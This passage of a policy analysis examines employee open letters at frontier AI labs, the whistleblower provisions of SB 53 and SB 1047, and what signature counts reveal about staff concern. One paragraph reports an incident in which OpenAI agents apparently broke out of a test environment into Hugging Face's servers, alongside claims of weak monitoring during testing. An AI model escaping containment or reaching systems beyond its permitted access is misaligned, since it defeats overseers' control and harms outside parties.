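According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one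 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The law meets part of the signatories' first two requests. Under the statute's text, published by FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports or retaliate against an employee for making them. The law doesn't meet the third and fourth requests, which were about speaking to the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as covering employees who warn the public, but the statute doesn't list the public as a recipient. SB 53 would therefore not protect an employee merely for signing an open letter.

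SB 53 excludes many employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted and narrowed eligibility, in part by removing contractors. An engineer who trains models but has no formal responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify either, although a separate California law protects employees in general when they report a legal violation to a public body. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what happens after a report, because the state emergency office that receives companies' incident reports lacks clear powers to make companies change course.

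No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that most existing protections depend on a specific kind of wrongdoing. They favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if the company has broken no law. The bill addresses the signatories' complaint about unregulated risks more fully than SB 53 does, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. All three were still proposals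 in August 2026.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats say that two OpenAI employees had raised a related concern with executives months earlier, about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

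### The October 2026 dismissals

The Hugging Face incident also led to a dispute over how freely OpenAI's safety staff could talk to outsiders. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of them: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine what happened.

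The Associated Press quoted OpenAI as saying that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not publish the details. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

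Korbak, Wang and Balesni reject this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, says he removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

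Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. Disappearing messages may suggest concealment, but many people use them for privacy. The two accounts also partly overlap. The researchers say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, so they could have followed normal practice and still broken a rule as the company understood it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The House Democrats have asked OpenAI what the three shared, with whom, and why it fired them for it.

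The case also shows a gap in SB 53. In 2024, the signatories asked for a way to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise", which fairly describes METR. The California law protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so it would not have covered a conversation with METR.

The dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punishes people for signing public letters, since neither side attributes them to a signature. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which hundreds of OpenAI employees endorsed in a staff statement that July. But employees deciding whether to sign something have to guess what the company will tolerate, and Korbak and colleagues fear that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, a letter circulated at OpenAI after October 2026 would attract fewer signatures than the same letter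 a month earlier, even if nobody's view of the risk had changed.

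## The 2024 employee letters for California's SB 1047

Three months after the right-to-warn signatories asked AI companies to change their own rules, more than 100 current and former lab employees asked the governor of California to impose rules on those companies by signing SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already objected to the bill, so some of these employees were publicly disagreeing with their employer about a decision due within weeks.

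SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, which only the largest developers could afford. It covered developers based anywhere, as long as they did business in California. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Critical harms included using a model to create a biological weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected employees who reported these dangers to the state. The legislature passed it by wide margins at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)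 reported his main objection, that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, still credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

### Where the companies stood

OpenAI opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024). It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The letter was signed by Jason Kwon, the strategy chief whose signature had appeared on the company's exit documents. He wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on the safe development of frontier systems, but that federal agencies had more of the expertise needed to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

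Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, both companies "expressed concerns", and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by anonymous supporters of the bill on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill.

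Anthropic had asked for amendments in July, and legislators adopted many of them. On 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but he said the company was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic liked the requirement that every large developer adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, and thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable. But it worried that the state could still take developers to court before any harm had occurred, that the auditing rules were ambiguous, and that the whistleblower protections were too broad and open to abuse (Anthropic, 2024).

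### Two former employees answer OpenAI

The day after Kwon's letter, two right-to-warn signatories wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" in OpenAI, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that it was lobbying against the bill.

Unlike the right-to-warn letter, this one accused a specific company. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They accepted that these incidents had not caused catastrophic harm, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system.

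They also answered OpenAI's objections to the bill. They wrote that Congress had shown no sign of acting and could override a California law if it ever did. They thought the warning that companies would leave the state was contrived, since OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had stayed. Their best argument was that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. If so, complying should have required little extra of OpenAI, and its real objection was to enforcement. OpenAI could have held that objection in good faith, because a company can follow a practice willingly and still not want a state official to judge whether it has done so properly. Anthropic had raised the same worry, though it leaned toward supporting the bill.

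OpenAI replied that Saunders and Kokotajlo had mischaracterised its position, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. Its stated opposition did not extend to all regulation, since Kwon had endorsed several federal bills. The two men knew this but thought those bills were far too weak.

This letter adds little to the right-to-warn letter as evidence of lab staff's views. Both men had already left OpenAI and criticised it publicly, so their views were known and they risked less by criticising it again.

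### The letter of 9 September

The larger letter came out on 9 September, three weeks before Newsom's deadline. Its signatories wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They thought it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. They called the bill a meaningful step forward and asked Newsom to sign it.

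Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the number of signatories as 113, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* gives it as around 120. Both describe the signatories as current and former employees. Three weeks later, the bill's sponsors left out "former" when they claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their press release about the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024).

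The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, gives the most useful breakdown. It counted 37 signatories who worked at companies opposing the bill. The table compares these figures with the number of names each lab had on the extinction statement by October 2024.

| Lab | Company's position on SB 1047 | Current staff who signed the September letter | Names on the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
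| Google DeepMind | Google raised concerns | 19 | 64 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 | 29 |
| Meta | Raised concerns | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Benefits likely outweighed costs | Among the other 76 | 15 |

The other 76 of the 113 were current employees of Anthropic and xAI, former employees of the labs, and people who signed anonymously. Tech.co mentions the former employees and anonymous signers in addition to the 37, which suggests that the 37 signed by name. It doesn't give a number for either group. If some of the anonymous signers also worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, more than 37 people were contradicting a current employer.

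By the Standard's count, about a third of the signatories had opposed their employers. The rest had left their companies, worked for a company that did not oppose the bill, or withheld their names. Tech.co was therefore wrong to report that more than 100 AI workers had "gone up against their employers".

The best-known signatories were all in that larger group. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but he had moved to Anthropic in May. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI. News reports led with these names, but the signatures that are the best evidence of conviction belong to less famous people. The sponsors' press release similarly listed three former OpenAI employees as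 available for interview, but nobody who still worked at a lab.

### Signing against an employer

Among signatories of the letters on AI risk, the 37 most clearly had something to lose by signing. They still worked for the companies concerned, apparently used their own names, and endorsed a bill their employers had already publicly opposed. An OpenAI employee who signed was asking Newsom to reject the advice that Kwon had given Wiener 19 days earlier.

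They were also acting against their companies' commercial interests, as the companies saw them. OpenAI had warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and any signer who held OpenAI shares stood to lose money if that was right. These employees therefore don't fit well with the motives critics had suspected in executives who signed the extinction statement, which were to advertise their products or to invite rules that would burden smaller rivals.

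Signing risked conflict with management, but that risk is easy to exaggerate. Skilled AI researchers could find other jobs quickly, and Anthropic was an obvious choice for those worried about safety. Firing 15 people for supporting a safety bill would also have generated publicity that helped the bill's sponsors. The risk differed between companies. Google's stated position on the bill was milder than OpenAI's. The three signers at Meta were contradicting both the company and Yann LeCun, its most prominent scientist, who signed a petition against the bill.

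OpenAI's staff seem to have found this letter easier to sign than the right-to-warn letter. Four current employees signed the right-to-warn letter in June, all anonymously, while 15 signed this one in September, apparently under their own names. This may be because each signatory was less exposed on a list of 113 people than on a list of 13, and because signing the later letter meant disagreeing with the company about a bill rather than accusing it of silencing people. Their views may also have changed over the summer, but the other explanations are simpler.

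Signers at Anthropic and xAI took much less risk. The Anthropic signers went slightly further than Amodei by asking Newsom to sign a bill that Amodei had only called probably beneficial, and perhaps by endorsing whistleblower protections that he thought too broad, but it is hard to imagine this causing them much trouble at work. Keele was agreeing with Musk. These people may have been just as worried as the 37, but their signatures are weaker evidence of it, because someone with only a mild preference for the bill could have signed too.

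If an employer's opposition to the bill deters people from signing, Anthropic should have had a higher signing rate than OpenAI. The Standard's figures can't be used to test this because they cover only the companies that opposed the bill. A higher rate at Anthropic would also have another explanation, since the company had long attracted people who worry about catastrophic risk.

### How many of the staff signed

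The signing rates were low at all three companies, though the estimates are rough. OpenAI's 15 signers would be 1.9% of 770 employees, SQ Magazine's figure from November 2023. The company was growing fast, so the true rate was probably lower. If OpenAI had doubled in size by September 2024, the rate was about 1%.

For Google DeepMind, the staff sizes of 1,000 and 2,500 used earlier for 2023 give signing rates of 1.9% and 0.8%. Many of its staff work in London, and some may have thought a California bill did not concern them. Meta's three signers are a negligible share of the company, and would be 0.6% of its AI staff even if it had only 500 people working on AI.

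The September letter had far fewer signers than the extinction statement at OpenAI (15 compared with 29) and Google DeepMind (19 compared with 64). A plausible reason is that employees feared contradicting their employers. The number hardly changed at Meta, whose leaders had also rejected the extinction statement. This is what one would expect if leaders' attitudes affect whether employees sign, but a difference between two people and three could easily be chance.

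The drop in signatures doesn't measure how many people were afraid to sign, because the two lists also differ in other ways. The extinction statement had been collecting names for 16 months, and at least three of OpenAI's 29 signatories (Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman) had left by September 2024, so the Standard could not have counted them as current employees. The extinction statement was also easier to endorse, since many more people can agree that extinction is worth preventing than can agree on how California should audit AI companies.

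### Supporting the bill without fearing catastrophe

Employees could have signed for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Axios introduced the bill as one that would protect whistleblowers, and after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, some employees may have cared most about that protection. Others may have wanted companies to be honest about their testing, or thought on principle that such a powerful industry should have some regulation.

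These explanations fit the SB 1047 letters less well than the right-to-warn letter. The right-to-warn letter's four principles protected criticism about risk in general, from misinformation to extinction. SB 1047 was narrower and, as Saunders and Kokotajlo describe it, protected people who told the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have done little for an engineer whose main worry was biased hiring software. An employee can also both want the protection and fear catastrophe. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Kokotajlo believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction and that the employees developing it are best placed to guard against this.

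The September signatories also directly endorsed the claim that severe risks might come soon. It was the first thing the letter asserted, so anyone who thought it was nonsense would have had to ignore it to sign. People do sometimes sign texts they only partly agree with, as Bruce Schneier did with the extinction statement, but they have more reason to read carefully when their employer takes the opposite position.

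The letter gives less indication of how large a catastrophe the signers feared. Its two examples, biological weapons and cyberattacks, involve people misusing AI. An employee could have signed without believing that an AI system could escape human control or that any catastrophe could kill everyone. The bill counted $500 million in damage from a cyberattack as a critical harm, and a person can think such an attack is likely but find talk of extinction absurd. The wording "may soon" also doesn't commit signers to a probability. The 37 signatures are good evidence that some employees took severe harm from AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that they expected human extinction.

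### Worried people who disliked the bill

An employee could also be very worried and still refuse to sign. In Anthropic's letter, Amodei called catastrophic risks the most serious problem in AI and thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, but he still wasn't sure that the bill was a good idea. He said experts disagreed because AI is advancing so fast that regulation is urgent, but also so fast that nobody yet knows which rules would work. An employee who was more concerned about not knowing which rules would work might have declined to support the bill without being any less worried about AI than Amodei.

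Others thought the bill would make AI less safe. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that it would end the open release of models, which he considered essential for safety research. Zachary Kallenborn, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote that AI risks are "worth worry" but need to be better understood before governments rush to regulate. Both asked Newsom to veto the bill. Neither worked at a frontier lab, but lab employees could easily have reasoned the same way, and anyone counting signatures would have taken them to be unconcerned.

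Lab employees do not seem to have written a comparable letter against the bill. Academics wrote on both sides, but the closest equivalent from industry is *Open Letter*, the petition that Gonzalez and Kallenborn signed. It lists 228 signatories, most of them founders, investors, engineers and academics. Only five give a frontier lab or its parent company as their employer. They are three people at Meta, a software engineer at Google, and Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University. The organisers collected names through an open web form, and at least four people appear twice, so the list is less reliable than one limited to verified employees.

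At OpenAI, 15 current employees publicly supported the bill and one publicly opposed it. Supporters may not have outnumbered opponents by 15 to one among all employees, because the company was already lobbying against the bill. Employees who opposed it therefore had no need to write to Newsom, while those who supported it had to speak for themselves. Meta had three signers on each side, which shows that a company's employees don't all agree with its position or with each other.

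## Calls to halt development: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute has twice called for a halt to advanced AI development. In March 2023, it published a letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. SB 1047, by contrast, would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest models but let them continue training. Lab employees had more reason to hesitate over the letter and the 2025 statement than over the extinction statement, which required nothing of their employers.

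### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit how well the labs followed them. Other AI research could continue.

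The signatories also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories responded, "That point is now."

Fortune (2023) reported that the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. *1000 researchers, CEOs*, in the trade magazine Computing, also mentions engineers at DeepMind, without giving a number.

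Any signature count from the letter's first days would have been unreliable. The letter spread on social media while the Future of Life Institute still meant it to be under embargo, and people maliciously added others' names. Sam Altman's name was reportedly added as a joke, according to the news site techyes. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Institute replied that it had improved its process and that the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. That assurance is little help in judging the thousands of names further down. The Institute now describes a stricter procedure for its open letters, with email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the signer directly or found a public declaration. An early signature that lists a lab affiliation is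 therefore weak evidence unless the person has confirmed it elsewhere.

Altman himself declined to sign. According to Meyer, he complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". His complaint was reasonable, because the signatories gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The Institute responded in its FAQs that total training computation is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. Altman also had a commercial reason to refuse. A ban on going beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which had already reached that level, while its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. Either reason is compatible with worrying about extinction, and two months later he signed the extinction statement.

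### What the pause letter's signers believed

Readers usually have to guess how far signatories agree with a statement. For the pause letter, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked them in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory from MIT, who they thought would be more likely to see a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about a quarter. They interviewed 21 signatories and offered those without time for an interview one of two questionnaires.

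Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. More than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. A large majority did not share the fears of apocalypse in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

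They signed because they all thought AI companies were moving too fast, and because they expected a famous letter to get attention. Some wanted regulators to act. Others wanted the public to understand the technology better, or hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few firms. A few feared human extinction. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. His signature looks the same as Vardi's on the published list.

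The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its sampling bias. Signatories with reservations may have been keener to reply, since an interview gave them a chance to explain themselves. Most of the dated conversations took place in late April and May 2023, after weeks of public argument about the letter, so some people may have remembered their agreement as weaker than it was. The students also summarize what they heard with phrases like "almost none" and "a large majority", without giving numbers. Even so, the interviews show that experts sometimes sign a letter while rejecting its central request, which makes it harder to believe that Bruce Schneier's experience with the extinction statement was just a personal slip.

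It is less clear how far the finding applies to lab employees. The people quoted in the study are mostly academics, though Phillip Isola of MIT had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI. A professor can sign a letter they mostly disagree with to start a debate and lose nothing, but a DeepMind engineer who did the same would have had to defend to colleagues a halt to their own work that the engineer didn't want. Lab employees who signed therefore probably agreed with more of the letter than the typical academic signer did, though nobody seems to have asked them.

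Struckman and Kupiec also did not look for people who agreed with the letter but didn't sign it, and among lab staff that group could be much larger.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is far shorter than the pause letter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A short introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction, so a signer could have any of these in mind. Like the organisers of the extinction statement, the Institute said it wanted to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

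The pause would have stopped training runs that labs were planning in 2023 and would have ended after a fixed time unless extended, whereas the prohibition would apply to a technology that does not yet exist and could last forever. Signers can reasonably disagree about how drastic the prohibition is. In the launch announcement (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But in a press release that December, the Future of Life Institute described it as a call for a ban until the conditions are met.

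According to the Institute, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade, so an employee who signs is asking governments to forbid what their employer is trying to do. On Russell's reading, though, a safety researcher could sign and go back to work without contradiction, because their job is to help meet the first condition.

The second condition could deter people who accept the first from signing. A researcher might think that superintelligence should not be built until it is proven safe, but that public opinion is a poor way to decide when to lift the prohibition. Critics of the statement also objected that enforcing a worldwide prohibition might require an international authority with dangerous powers.

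### Fifteen current employees

When the statement launched on 22 October 2025, its signatories included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The best later count is in the Future of Life Institute's own ratings of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence collected up to 8 November. The Institute found six current staff members of Anthropic on the list, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but nobody from Meta or xAI and no corporate leaders from any of the five companies. The chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did sign, so running an AI company did not rule out signing.

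The count of zero signers from Meta is uncertain, because a Future of Life Institute newsletter soon after the launch named Meta among the companies whose AI researchers had signed. The institute may have meant a former employee, or a signer may have left Meta before the count. One more signer would not change the overall result much.

These are tiny shares of the labs' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reproduces LinkedIn headcounts from July 2026: 5,567 at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. At those headcounts, about 0.11%, 0.04% and 0.05% of employees signed, or one in 1,750 across the three companies. The companies had fewer staff in November 2025, but even if each had been half the size, only one in 875 would have signed. The count of lab signatories also stops 17 days after the launch.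 The statement had almost 65,000 signatures when the newsletter went out and more than 120,000 by early December, so a few more lab employees may have signed later.

The Institute's ratings give totals but no names, so it is hard to match the 15 signatures with reasons. Among former lab employees, Daniel Kokotajlo said he signed because he thought the statement was basically common sense, though he accepted that it was not a detailed policy. Geoffrey Hinton also signed.

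Public comments by Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, suggest how a current employee might reason. He has repeatedly said that racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe is a bad idea, and that he wishes people could coordinate to avoid it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would rapidly improve their successors, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". He thought people would have to coordinate on a slowdown to survive. Gao was explaining his support for a different statement at the time, so his comments show only that a person can hold this view, say so publicly and keep working at OpenAI.

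### Were the others unconcerned?

The simplest explanation for the 15 signatures, that few people at the labs are worried about superintelligence, is hard to reconcile with the other lists. More than 100 employees of the same three companies had signed the extinction statement by October 2024, about seven times as many, when the companies were smaller. Evan Hubinger's remarks in September 2026 also count against this explanation. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and according to Fortune, he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger can't speak for all of Anthropic, but he leads its alignment science, and another current employee publicly backed some of the same claims.

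Only a small minority of lab employees signed either statement. This is not good evidence that the rest are unconcerned, because the count would also be low if many were worried but disliked the idea of a prohibition. Many may still be unconcerned, and someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has little reason to sign anything about it.

Some certainly do. Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argue that many people who joined labs to work on existential safety would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race, and should say so publicly. They offer no survey to support "many". The discussion that followed gives some reasons why a person who takes the risk seriously might not join them:

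- One reply held that a ban might be nice in theory but was not remotely feasible politically.
- Another warned that calling for a pause too early could look like crying wolf and use up political will that people might need later. Its author had signed the 2023 pause letter and now thought it premature.
- An OpenAI employee objected that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power pile up, ready for use as soon as the pause ended.

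The OpenAI employee is hard to classify as either worried or unworried about AI risk. They saw only a tiny chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades, and felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work. But they also considered dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, and would happily support banning it in advance. Someone with these views might sign the 2025 statement but refuse to sign the 2023 letter, although the letter looks like the milder request.

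A few forum comments can't show how common such views are, especially since people who write on AI safety forums are unusually interested in the subject. But if the prohibition kept worried employees from signing, more of them should be willing to sign texts without one, and more did. Employees of all three labs signed a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on international limits for AI, and in July 2026 more than 1,000 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for the means to slow down, not for a halt. A lot had changed by July 2026, including what AI could do, so the wording can't fully explain the larger number.

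### Fear and recruitment

Employees may also have kept quiet because of their employers. No leader of the five companies had signed, so an employee who did would be openly challenging the company's main goal without protection. The evidence for this explanation is strongest at Meta. According to the summary of reviewers' findings in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's whistleblowing policies are reasonable on paper but undermined by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent". An employee there who read that would hesitate to sign. But few people at Meta signed any of the earlier statements either, perhaps partly because of who chooses to work there.

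Fear is a weaker explanation at OpenAI. Fifteen current employees backed SB 1047 in September 2024 while the company was lobbying against it, but only four signed the superintelligence statement. OpenAI's staff may have become more afraid in between, but the bill was the more immediate threat to the company, and signing in support of it was at least as provocative. Gao has also argued openly for a slowdown, and one of those who disagreed with him about a ban defended the freedom of OpenAI's staff to speak about it.

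Employees may have reasons not to sign besides fear of dismissal. Bagiński and Buteau accept that researchers may want to preserve their "political capital", meaning their influence over colleagues and managers. A safety researcher who hopes to persuade executives to delay a risky release may not want a reputation for wanting the whole project banned. This would keep the most worried people off the list, but these decisions are private, so there is little evidence of how often this happens.

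The Institute may not have asked many lab employees to sign. It wanted to show that opposition to superintelligence was broad, and its announcement gave most space to famous people from outside the industry, including Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, religious leaders and actors. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, described the signatories as scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Hardin's announcement quotes no current employee of a frontier lab. If the two lab employees SiliconANGLE named were the only ones at launch, the other 13 signed over the next 17 days, when the statement was already in the news. A campaign inside the labs would more likely have produced a group of signatures on the first day, as happened with the extinction statement.

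Weak recruitment and dislike of a prohibition could easily explain so low a number, even if the staff were neither unconcerned nor afraid to sign. The available evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Nothing indicates that the Institute showed the statement to every researcher at the three labs, so 15 is the minimum number who supported it.

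## The 2026 statement on pacing automated AI research

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down in case the world ever needs them. By the end of that day, 1,134 people had signed it, including 1,054 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those 1,054 are about 70 times as many as the 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the superintelligence statement in its first 17 days.

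### What the signers ask for

*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the leading AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. The signers write that the resulting speedup is hard to predict, but they see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Governments and companies may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. They don't have that option now, because a company or country that slows down alone expects its competitors to overtake it, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together.

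The signers end the statement with a single request, for the US government to back international work on technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't specify what the tools should be, what would justify using them, or who would decide. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

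In the statement, the signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Some of the coverage missed this, including a CNN story that ABC11 ran under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That is a fair description of the text but too sweeping as a claim about the signers, since several of them wrote publicly that they want a slowdown.

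The wording helps to explain the number of signatures. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the drafters made three useful choices. They separated preparing to intervene from intervening, they wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "slowdown", and they avoided spelling out how bad the danger might be. The statement does not use the word "extinction". An employee could sign it to support preparation while doubting that anyone will ever need to slow AI down.

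Anthropic co-founders Ben Mann and Jack Clark illustrate how much a statement's text matters. Neither is among the signatories of the extinction statement, but both signed this one. Mann may have become more worried since 2023, when he told a reporter that he was not too concerned, or he may have found this statement easier to agree with.

### Organisers and verification

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gives a total of "verified signatories" but does not explain how they were verified.

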